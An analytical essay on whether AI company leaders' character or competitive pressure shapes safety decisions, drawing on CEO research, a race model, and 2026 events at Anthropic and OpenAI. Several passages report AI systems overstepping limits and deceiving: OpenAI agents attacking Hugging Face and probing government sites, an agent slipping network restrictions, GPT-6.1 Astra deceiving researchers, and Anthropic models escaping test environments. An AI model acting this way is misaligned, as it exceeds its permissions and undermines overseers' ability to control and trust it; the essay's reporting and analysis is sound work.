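Chief executives seldom agree to take personality tests for researchers, so Chatterjee and Hambrick, in *It's All about Me* (2007), looked for signs of narcissism in public documents. They defined narcissism as an inflated view of oneself and a constant need for admiration, not as a mental illness. They studied 111 chief executives who led computer hardware and software companies between 1992 and 2004.

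They combined four measures in an index. The first was the chief executive's photograph in the annual report, which scored highest if it was large and showed nobody else. The second was how often press releases named the chief executive. The third was the share of first-person pronouns the chief executive used in interviews that were singular ("I", "me", "my") rather than plural ("we", "us", "our"). The fourth was how much more the chief executive earned than the second-best-paid executive. To reduce the risk of reverse causation, they took these measurements early in each chief executive's tenure and looked at what the company did afterwards.

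Companies whose leaders scored high changed strategy more often and made more and larger acquisitions. Their results were more extreme, both good and bad, but on average no better or worse than those of other companies. Investors who hold shares in many companies can accept this, since the big gains offset the big losses. Such swings are more worrying with a dangerous technology, because a very good year doesn't undo a catastrophe.

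In a later study, Chatterjee and Hambrick (2011) found that narcissistic chief executives paid less attention than others to their company's recent performance, and more to public praise, when deciding how much risk to take. This is a plausible danger for AI founders, who receive an unusual amount of praise.

Neither study measured safety. Kashmiri, Nicol and Arora (2017) came closer in *Me, Myself, and I*, finding that companies with more narcissistic leaders launched more radical products and had more crises over harmful ones. Some of those crises may have happened because a company that launches more new products has more chances to get one wrong.

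These measures of narcissism are open to doubt. *Narcissism and the Use of Personal Pronouns Revisited* (Carey et al., 2015) reported almost no relation between saying "I" and scoring high on a narcissism questionnaire among nearly 5,000 people. A large photograph may have been the publicity department's idea. A wide pay gap can mean that the board fears losing a talented leader, or that the leader controls the board, which shows power rather than narcissism. Averaging several imperfect measures can still be useful across 111 people because some of the errors cancel out, but they don't cancel out when the measures are used to judge one person.

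None of these studies scored the leader of a major AI company. Chatterjee and Hambrick's data end in 2004, before OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind existed. Their index would also give odd results today. Judged by pay, Altman would look humble compared with Brockman, and so would Amodei compared with his co-founders.

### Power and risk in the laboratory

Experiments can avoid reverse causation because the researcher decides who feels powerful. In the five studies in *Power, Optimism, and Risk-Taking*, Anderson and Galinsky (2006) either asked people how powerful they generally felt or prompted some participants to think about power. Those who felt more powerful or received the prompt were more optimistic about dangers and more willing to gamble. In a negotiation exercise, people with a stronger sense of power also took the risk of revealing more of what they wanted. Greater optimism about the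 risks explained much of the difference in risk-taking.

This suggests that power itself could make a leader less careful, even one who never sought it. But the later experiments don't all agree. *Power, Risk, and the Status Quo* (Maner and colleagues, 2007) found that people with a strong desire for power became more cautious when they had it and might lose it, apparently because they wanted to protect their position. *Something to Lose and Nothing to Gain* (Jordan, Sivanathan and Galinsky, 2011) found instead that people took more risks when their power was insecure than when it was secure.

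AI founders hold insecure power, since a rival could overtake any of them within months, and the experiments conflict on the effects of insecure power. The studies are also very different from a real release decision. Their participants were mostly students, who felt powerful for a few minutes and risked very little. A founder has held power for years, has advisers who can object, and has seen earlier risks turn out well or badly.

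### The Goldwater rule

In 1964 the American magazine *Fact* asked more than 12,000 psychiatrists whether Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president, was psychologically fit for the office. About 2,400 replied, and nearly half said he was not. Some offered diagnoses, though they had never examined him. Goldwater sued the magazine for libel and won.

The American Psychiatric Association adopted the Goldwater rule in 1973. Under the rule, members may discuss psychiatric matters with the public in general terms, but it is unethical for them to give a professional opinion about a public figure unless they have examined that person and have the person's authorization to speak. The rule binds only the association's members, so it does not stop a journalist from calling a founder a narcissist or a psychologist from scoring a founder's speech for personality traits.

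A diagnosis would probably add little at an AI company, though some psychiatrists object that the rule silences the people best able to warn the public about a dangerous leader. Directors can act on a founder's misconduct without a diagnosis, and if there is no misconduct, a diagnosis made from interviews is a poor reason to remove anyone.

### From factories to AI companies

Options, deadlines and dependence on outside money all exist at AI companies, though not always in the same form. Founders mostly hold shares, so they bear losses as well as gains. But shares act somewhat like options if the possible harm is large enough. If a model does $1 trillion of damage, the owners of a company worth $100 billion can lose at most $100 billion, and the public bears the rest.

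The evidence on deadlines applies more directly to AI companies. A rival's launch date can make people overlook a remote danger as easily as an earnings forecast can, and a listed AI company faces both. Cohn and Wardlaw's results suggest that a company would be most tempted to cut safety work when money runs short. A laboratory that has just raised billions may therefore face less of this pressure than one struggling to pay for its computers, though that could change quickly if investors lost interest.

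Workplace injuries are very different from the harm AI might cause. At ordinary companies in Caskey and Ozel's study, about one worker in 27 was injured each year, so a careless manager soon had a bad record. Those workers could also complain, join a union or ask for higher pay to do dangerous work. Cohn and Wardlaw found that companies were worth about 6% less for each standard deviation of additional injury risk, as measured by their injury rates, which gives even a selfish owner a reason to care. An AI disaster might be rare, happen years after a model's release and harm people who never dealt with the company. If several companies' models contributed to it, it might be impossible to tell whose was to blame. AI companies therefore probably have weaker incentives to be careful, and researchers have far fewer accidents to study to learn how much weaker.

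Defective medical devices are a closer comparison to unsafe AI than workplace injuries are, because they hurt people outside the company and the maker often learns of the danger first. In that industry, leaders with larger stakes were slower to act, and slowest when the defect was severe, which is some cause for concern.

This evidence cannot establish why a particular founder made a particular decision. Among 10,800 workers at companies that just met their forecasts, a rate of one injury for every 24 workers means 450 injuries, compared with 400 at the ordinary rate. Even if the pressure to meet forecasts caused all 50 extra injuries, eight out of nine would have happened anyway, and nobody could tell from the figures which ones the pressure caused. A critic who cites such a study to explain a particular AI release has the same problem, plus the uncertainty of applying factory data to software.

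A board or regulator can respond to a higher injury rate without knowing which injuries were the extra ones. Mukherjee and his colleagues suggest that the FDA use executives' shareholdings to decide which device makers to inspect more closely, without accusing any particular executive of wrongdoing. Chircop and colleagues found that stock options did less harm where directors had fewer other commitments and so more time to supervise. *How Board Independence Can Affect Employee Safety and Health* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) reports that after companies moved to more independent boards, the probability of a safety violation at one of their sites fell by 17% relative to the average.

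## Would a different leader facing the same competition decide differently?

Amodei, Altman and Hassabis have different backgrounds, fortunes and temperaments, but all three warn that AI is dangerous and keep releasing stronger models. One explanation is that their companies face the same competition. A company that waits to release a model loses customers to its rivals. Investors then offer it less money, it can afford fewer computers, and its best researchers leave. Its leader may be just as careful as before, but that care now applies to a model few people use.

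This structural view can hold even if character matters a great deal. Someone who would rather fall behind than take a risk is unlikely to start an AI company, raise billions of dollars for it or keep its investors' confidence. The people who could realistically replace Altman or Amodei may therefore be too similar to them to decide differently.

According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without regulation. This view excuses their own companies' releases.

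Observers tend to overestimate how much character explains behavior. In a 1967 experiment, the psychologists Edward Jones and Victor Harris showed people essays for or against Fidel Castro. Even when readers knew that the writer had been assigned a side, they tended to think that the writer of a pro-Castro essay really favored Castro. The psychologist Lee Ross later used the term "fundamental attribution error" for this habit of explaining behavior by personality and overlooking the situation. Someone who sees Altman hurry out a model and concludes that he is reckless may be making the same mistake. But a chief executive has some choice of release date, so the date may still reveal something about him.

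### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out what competition alone could do to safety. In their model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI:

- Each team has a capability, c, which is its skill at building AI. Chance sets it somewhere between 0 and a maximum, µ.
- Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
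- The team with the highest score, c − s, wins the race.
- The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- Enmity, e, is how much a team minds losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

A team gains little by reducing its precautions when µ is large, because skill then mostly decides the race. When µ is close to 0, every team drops all its precautions.

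Suppose two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1 do not know how capable either team is, and both choose the same safety level, s. If one team lowers its level by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, so it gains ε × s × e/µ. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the cut raises the risk of disaster by ε, for an expected loss of ε/2. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss, at s = µ/(2e). Here that is 0.5, so the race ends in disaster half the time, although both teams would prefer a safer race.

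With n teams, the formula becomes s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. Armstrong and his colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
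| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Greater enmity always makes disaster more likely, and adding rivals usually does too. Information about capabilities also raises the risk, because a team that knows it is weak cuts corners on safety, and so does a leading team that knows a rival is close behind. But extra teams can lower the risk if skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capability, because then only weak teams cut corners and the winner of a larger field is rarely weak. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%.

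A leader's character can enter this model through enmity. A founder who cannot bear to lose to a former colleague has high enmity, and so does one who sincerely believes the rival would misuse the technology, as Musk believed of Hassabis in 2017. Real fear of what others would do with AI can therefore lead a leader to cut safety further.

Armstrong and his colleagues gave all teams the same enmity, but we can use their setup to see what happens if only one leader changes. If someone with an enmity of 0.5 replaces one leader in the two-team race with a 50% risk, that team chooses a safety level of about 0.78. Its rival also raises its safety level, to about 0.68, because it has to give up less safety to keep up. The risk of disaster falls to 28%, though the team with the new leader wins only 40% of the time.

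If every team knows the others' capabilities, however, replacing the leader of the front-running team does not change its safety. That team can raise its safety only until the second team would try to overtake it, and this limit equals its lead divided by the second team's enmity. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the front-runner's safety is 0.3. If the second team's enmity were 0.5, the front-runner's safety would be 0.6.

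AI companies publish test results and can try each other's products, so they are probably closer to this second case, though they know less about their rivals' unreleased systems. That supports the structural view. But the model has a single race with one winner, whereas real companies release one system after another and can slow down after an accident or negotiate with each other. Armstrong and his colleagues suggested agreements to stop teams from undercutting one another, and on 30 November 2026 Altman and Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human intelligence (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

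Leaders also help create the competition they face. When Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic, they added a team to the race. In the model, adding a third team raises the risk from 50% to 67% if e = 1 and no team knows its own or any other team's capability. A new team could still make the race safer if it persuaded the others to take more care, as Anthropic's founders hoped.

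### Do chief executives matter?

The best way to separate a leader's influence from a company's is to follow leaders who change companies. In *Managing with Style* (2003), Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar tracked about 500 senior managers who had worked for more than one large American company. They found that if a company borrowed more or bought more businesses than expected under a particular manager, that manager's next company tended to do the same.

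When a company borrows more or expands under a new manager, the board may have chosen that manager because it already wanted the change. Edward Fee, Charles Hadlock and Joshua Pierce studied companies whose chief executives had died, fallen ill or reached retirement, since boards do not choose the timing of these departures. They found no unusually large changes in company policy afterwards. A different leader may therefore bring different decisions mainly when the board wants them.

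Timothy Quigley and Donald Hambrick (2015) instead measured how much of the variation in American companies' performance was linked to who was in charge, and found that this share grew substantially between 1950 and 2009. Markus Fitza (2014) had already objected that researchers using such methods mistake luck for leadership. Suppose that profits are pure luck and every chief executive serves four years. Some will have four good years and others four bad ones, so who is in charge will seem to explain about a quarter of the variation in profits. Quigley and Scott Graffin replied that the effect is still well above chance when measured with a better statistical method, and Fitza disagreed again.

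These studies are strong evidence that leaders sometimes matter, but they measured borrowing, acquisitions and profits, not safety decisions. Profits depend on the whole economy, so a chief executive may have little influence on them but could still decide alone to skip a safety test.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

In 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. The company promised to pause development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped that promise on 24 February 2026.

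Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement: tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. The company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

The promise had been weaker than many people thought. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund point to a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. They had thought a pause was unlikely even before the change.

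Anthropic lost trust rather than sales when it dropped the pledge. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments. Holden Karnofsky, the husband of co-founder Daniela Amodei, led the work on the new version of the policy, so the founders' circle was closely involved.

An ambitious leader would want to drop a promise that might soon stop the company from growing, and so would any leader with rivals close behind. Legal risk is another reason to promise less, since a California law allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own safety framework. Sincere concern about safety could lead someone to keep the promise, or to drop it so that less careful companies did not take the lead.

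How Anthropic dropped the promise is more informative. A leader who cared only about appearances could have kept the popular promise and used the footnote when necessary. Anthropic instead announced the change, kept its existing safeguards and promised regular reports on its models' risks, which is mild evidence of good faith. But Williams and Freund argue that a company worried about falling behind should push harder for rules that bind everyone, and that Anthropic has done less of this than its own reasoning calls for.

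Amodei was chief executive when Anthropic made the promise and when it withdrew it, so a change of leader cannot explain the reversal. Either circumstances or his priorities changed. He also had more to lose from a pause once the company was large.

### A model for selected customers

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but released it only to selected organizations, through Project Glasswing, so that they could fix their software before others had similar tools. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, notes in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

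Anthropic gave up the revenue it could have earned from a general release, but it still charged for limited access to the model. About 50 organizations had access, at five times the price of Anthropic's best public model, according to Claude Fast's *Claude Mythos Preview*, a software vendor's guide. By September the public could use Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic describes as the same model as the restricted Mythos 5.1 with stricter safeguards, according to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*. Anthropic therefore restricted the most dangerous abilities for longer than it restricted the technology as a whole.

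The trustees who elect most of Anthropic's directors had a part in the decision, along with its leaders. Concern about hackers would give a company reason to restrict the release, and so would fear of lawsuits from their victims. Competition would normally push a company to sell the model widely, but one with a clear lead can wait, as in the race model. An ambitious founder might want the revenue from wide sales, or might enjoy running the company whose model was too dangerous to sell. Anthropic may also have restricted the release because the model was expensive to run, as its high price suggests, and the company lacked the computers to offer it to everyone.

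A leader does not always choose such limits freely. Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that the Trump administration asked OpenAI in June to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approve access customer by customer. Anyone running OpenAI would have faced the same request.

### OpenAI's pauses and a shelved model

OpenAI slowed model development in August after its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, an AI start-up. It had also found preliminary evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might have reached the level of hacking ability that its safety rules call "Critical". OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning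 run remained on hold.

OpenAI described "great cost and delays" to its research. It estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored, and this extra computing is still needed after a pause ends. But the delay to its products was short. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, less than a month after the announcement.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the result. The framework also requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical level. A different chief executive would therefore have had to either slow down too or ignore the company's written rules soon after a widely reported attack.

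The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent used a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. It announced the pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that lawmakers and technology experts were pressing AI companies to slow down at the time, though President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

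OpenAI says this pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网 based on TechCrunch's coverage. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), in the Beijing newspaper 北京商报, reports that OpenAI gave up research time and abandoned the affected training run. But ChatGPT kept running, and OpenAI launched two other models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, at about the same time. It was also short of computing power. Earlier that month it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). If the pause freed some computers to serve customers, it set OpenAI back less than it seemed.

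On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It was more persistent in completing tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorized behavior. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model had also tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers.

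OpenAI lost the sales of what was expected to be a major improvement, but it was already selling GPT-6 Astra and released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Researchers raised the concerns, but the company's leaders could accept or reject the recommended safeguards. The timing was also useful, because AI executives were due to meet Trump the next day. Still, The Wall Street Journal reported the decision first, and a leader who mainly wanted praise would more likely have announced it himself.

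Here is what each explanation would have led us to expect:

| Decision | Ambition | Competition | Liability | Sincere concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its pause pledge | Drop it | Drop it | Drop it | Keep it, or drop it to stay ahead of careless rivals |
| Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview | Sell it widely, or gain prestige by holding it back | Sell it widely, unless far ahead | Restrict it | Restrict it |
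| OpenAI pauses in August and September | Pause if another incident could ruin the company | Pause briefly, if at all | Pause | Pause, perhaps for longer |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Release it, or protect the company's reputation | Release it, unless customers would reject it | Shelve it | Shelve it |

A leader who fears liability and one who sincerely cares about safety would act in almost the same way, and ambition can explain nearly any decision if the leader is thinking far enough ahead. Even competition does not always favor speed, since few businesses want an agent that lies to them or exceeds its instructions. Greed for the next month's revenue is a poor explanation for the last three rows of the table, but few serious critics accuse these leaders of that.

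A less publicized decision is easier to interpret. Anthropic says it delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for a new model by six weeks, although no safety incident had forced it to. Competitive pressure was a reason not to delay, and without an incident there was less legal reason to wait. Sincere concern would explain the delay, but ambition might too, because Amodei was calling for laws to slow AI development and could cite the delay as proof that he meant it. Ambition is a less convincing explanation if the rest of the company's research slowed down too, because six weeks would then be a lot to lose just to support an argument.

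The two companies also responded to similar problems in similar ways. After reviewing more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had escaped their test environments and reached outside systems. According to 北京商报, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and paused nonessential training. Amodei and Altman have very different reputations, so this is good evidence that circumstances can matter more than character once something has gone wrong. It is weaker evidence of how either leader behaves before an accident, when nobody outside the company is watching.

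### Comparing companies' safety frameworks

If leaders make a difference, it might show in the safety rules their companies write. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere, a smaller developer, to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

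A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54%. This counts against a strict structural view, since at least one company had adopted each of those practices while facing competition. The gap was widest for governance, or who decides and who checks the decision. Anthropic scored 75% for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk, while the median company scored zero.

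But these scores measure what companies promised in writing, and Anthropic dropped its pause pledge only after the study appeared. A high score could reflect a careful founder or a large policy department. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first, so their scores may partly reflect Anthropic's influence. If so, comparing the scores understates how much Anthropic's leaders mattered, because their decision also raised their rivals' scores.

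There are too few AI companies to separate a leader's effect from the effects of other differences between them. Anthropic differs from OpenAI in its age, ownership, customers and staff as well as its chief executive, and many of its staff chose it for its reputation for safety. A link between a leader's trait and a company's safety could also be luck. If two of five leaders share a trait that has no effect on safety, there is still a one-in-ten chance that they run the two safest companies.

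Bertrand and Schoar could follow hundreds of managers from one company to another, but no one has yet been chief executive of two leading AI companies. Amodei changed roles as well as employers when he moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. The closest thing to an experiment was Altman's dismissal in November 2023, but he returned within days, too soon to compare his safety decisions with a successor's.

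## Are company leaders' warnings about AI danger a bid for influence?

The leaders of the biggest AI companies keep warning about the harm their products could do, though competition gives every AI company a reason to play it down. Some rivals and officials think the leaders do it for advantage. In June 2025 Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told reporters that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "believes that AI is so scary that only they should do it". Amodei called this an outrageous lie. That October David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In November Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a senator alarmed by an Anthropic report on AI-assisted hacking, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture."

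These critics had interests of their own. Nvidia wants to sell chips to China, and Amodei wants the government to restrict those sales. Meta was giving away open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and strict rules could have made that impossible. Sacks is a technology investor. Their interests are a reason not to take their word about Anthropic's intentions, but readers can judge their argument about regulation without trusting them.

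### How rules can help the companies they bind

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often want regulation because a regulator can keep their competitors out. One of his examples was trucking, where federal licensing shut out many new firms. Economists call it regulatory capture when rules, or the officials who enforce them, come to serve an industry instead of the public.

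Suppose a testing law costs every AI developer $10 million a year. A company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.02% of that on testing, while a start-up with $50 million would spend 20%. A law that made developers liable for whatever others did with their models could hurt open-weight developers even more, because they cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. They might stop releasing models, and companies that sell access to closed models would gain. Anthropic has never released an open-weight model and declined to endorse such models in July 2026, according to *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (Wheatley, 2026).

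Critics also see the warnings as advertising, because calling a model dangerous implies that it is capable. In February 2019 OpenAI, where Amodei was then a research leader, withheld the full version of a text generator called GPT-2 for fear of misuse, and released it nine months later. Some researchers called the delay a publicity stunt, though a company sincerely worried about misuse would have acted in much the same way.

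A leader can profit from a warning and still mean it. The economist Bruce Yandle noted in 1983 that Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists on principle and the bootleggers because the bans increased their own sales. A founder who fears AI and would gain from rules on it has both kinds of motive.

Karpf (2026), who studies political communication, makes a version of the accusation in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, though he believes that Amodei has a conscience and means what he says. He objects that Amodei asks the government to require testing and auditing that Anthropic already does, and that Anthropic can revise its proposals whenever they get in its way. He would prefer that regulators hold companies liable for the harm their products cause. He adds that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public".

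### The calls of September 2026

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Four days later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly.

Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was that OpenAI's agents had just attacked Hugging Face. He feared that in six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. He said Anthropic had had milder incidents of the same kind.

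Amodei proposed that AI companies admit outside evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Of these, Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators. Umoh points out in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* that the limits depend on the whole industry acting together.

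The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that Musk replied "Dario is right", and that Altman wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and would accept similar outside oversight. Hassabis had suggested earlier in the year that no company could slow down alone without regulation. Trump said that "very negative forces" were raising fears about things that "won't happen".

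Three weeks before he agreed, Altman had come close to making the capture accusation himself. In an August podcast he worried that people frightened by AI's risks would want to "trade off a lot of liberty for safety", and that control could end up with a few companies. Wheatley took this as a thinly veiled reference to Amodei. Altman could consistently hold both positions if he objects to one company controlling AI but not to limits that apply to every company.

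A joint slowdown could also save the companies money. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that spending billions on a race to build the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch. If every company trains fewer large models, each spends less and none falls behind. Competition law generally forbids such agreements between rivals because in most industries they harm customers. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

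### What an insincere warner would do differently

These leaders began warning about AI before they had products to sell, which suggests they didn't invent the danger as marketing. Musk compared building AI to "summoning the demon" in 2014. In February 2015, months before OpenAI existed, Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Amodei co-wrote a paper on AI accidents in 2016. Its running example, a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase, would do little to promote AI. When Hassabis and his co-founders sold DeepMind to Google in 2014, they reportedly asked for an ethics board.

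This makes it unlikely that the leaders made up their fears for the stock market listings of 2026. But fear could attract money before the companies had products. Musk gave OpenAI tens of millions of dollars partly because AI frightened him. A person can also hold a belief for ten years and still choose when and how loudly to voice it to suit the business.

If a leader's warnings are insincere, we should also expect them to focus on dangers that make the product look powerful. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that the companies were again discussing threats to humanity's existence while giving less attention to present dangers, such as the military's use of AI to kill people. The Hugging Face attack is a mixed case, because it made OpenAI's agents look powerful but the company look careless. Amodei's remark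 about Anthropic's own incidents is less flattering, and so more credible, than his forecast about the internet.

Support for a new rule is better evidence of sincerity if the rule would bind the speaker. Altman's record is the least consistent. In May 2023 he asked the Senate for an agency to license powerful models. The next month Time magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to soften its AI law. Two years later, with a new administration in office, he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". In September 2026 he favored shared limits. He may have changed his mind three times, but shifts in the political climate would explain his statements at least as well.

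In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophes. OpenAI opposed it, and Google objected to parts of it. Anthropic asked legislators to remove most of the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. After they made many of the changes it wanted, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Its requests support the complaint that it has lobbied to weaken safety bills. Musk backed the bill, though his own company would have had to obey it. The governor vetoed it.

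Anthropic endorsed the narrower law that California passed in 2025, which puts its heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Lawfare notes that Amodei repeatedly asks legislators to spare smaller companies that are not building the most advanced models. A company using regulation to crush start-ups would not ask for those exemptions. Sacks's charge that Anthropic was harming start-ups is therefore weaker than Karpf's charge that large companies are choosing the rules that will apply to them.

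Warnings can also hurt a company politically. Trump has called talk of AI's risks to humanity a "HOAX", and his administration decides on export controls and government contracts. Anthropic's prospectus lists a public backlash among the risks to its business, although companies list almost every conceivable risk to protect themselves from lawsuits. *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that some AI executives are privately frustrated by talk of handing decisions over to AI because they fear it feeds the backlash. But a warning that annoys a president can still be popular with voters. The political harm may also have been brief. By November, Amodei could cite a White House accord that recommended outside evaluators across the industry.

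When judging whether a warning is sincere, conduct that contradicts it usually matters most. In March 2023, Musk signed an open letter asking AI labs to pause training of the most powerful models for six months. He had incorporated xAI that same month, and a pause would have helped it catch up, so his signature is poor evidence of sincerity, even though he had warned about AI in 2014.

Anthropic's conduct is harder to interpret. In November the evaluation group METR reported that the company was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). This looks bad for a leader who had called for a slowdown, though he had wanted a joint one and had made the call only weeks earlier. The finding also supports his claim that AI development was speeding up. A leader who only wanted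 to look responsible would have been unwise to let METR measure it.

Private statements are harder to find, but Coxon's resignation offers some evidence. He had worked at both companies and was attacking them when he wrote that AI's builders "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" within about four years. He had no reason to improve their image, so his account leaves little support for the idea that the warnings are pure marketing. It does not clear the leaders, who by his description believe they are risking everyone's lives and continue anyway.

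### The statement against Anthropic

*Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed the MisAnthropic Statement by 24 November. *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the organizers' charges against Anthropic include breaking its safety pledge and warning the public about recursive self-improvement while pitching it to stock market investors as a core advantage.

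A company's leaders can warn the public that AI is very dangerous and tell investors that it is very valuable without contradicting themselves, because a technology can be both. A company that expected its AI to improve itself would mislead investors by leaving this out. If Anthropic's founders had told investors in private that the danger was exaggerated, that would be strong evidence of insincerity, but no such remark has become public.

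*The MisAnthropic Statement* also accuses Anthropic of lobbying for "self-serving regulation". People with opposite complaints can endorse that phrase. Supporters of open-weight models may take it to mean rules that are too strict for everyone else, and campaigners for a pause may think of rules too weak to stop Anthropic. Either charge could be true of a particular bill, but readers can't check it without knowing which bill is meant.

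Some of the signatories compete with Anthropic or do business with its competitors. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company, and Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes open-weight models. Dan Hendrycks, who heads the organization behind the statement, became a safety adviser to xAI in 2023 for a salary of one dollar. Most of the others are academics, writers and campaigners with no obvious financial stake. In 2023, the same organization organized a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed it.

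### Agreed limits, and how to measure them

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. They proposed limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved, and companies would have to prove they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. As Constantin notes, they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored the limit. Until someone settles those details, the proposal requires OpenAI to give up almost nothing.

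The form of a limit also affects who benefits. Suppose the leading company's best model scores 100 on some scale and improves by 4 points a month, while its rival's scores 90 and improves by 3. A ceiling of 110 stops the leader after two and a half months, and the rival draws level in under seven. A speed limit of 2 points a month for both keeps the gap at 10 points indefinitely. Amodei, whose company Karpf describes as winning the race, proposed limits on the rate of progress. Altman and Brockman proposed ceilings. Each plan fits its author's position only roughly. Without any rule, the leader's advantage would grow to 22 points in a year, so even the speed limit would leave it with a smaller lead. Each plan also includes other conditions, such as audits or proof of safeguards.

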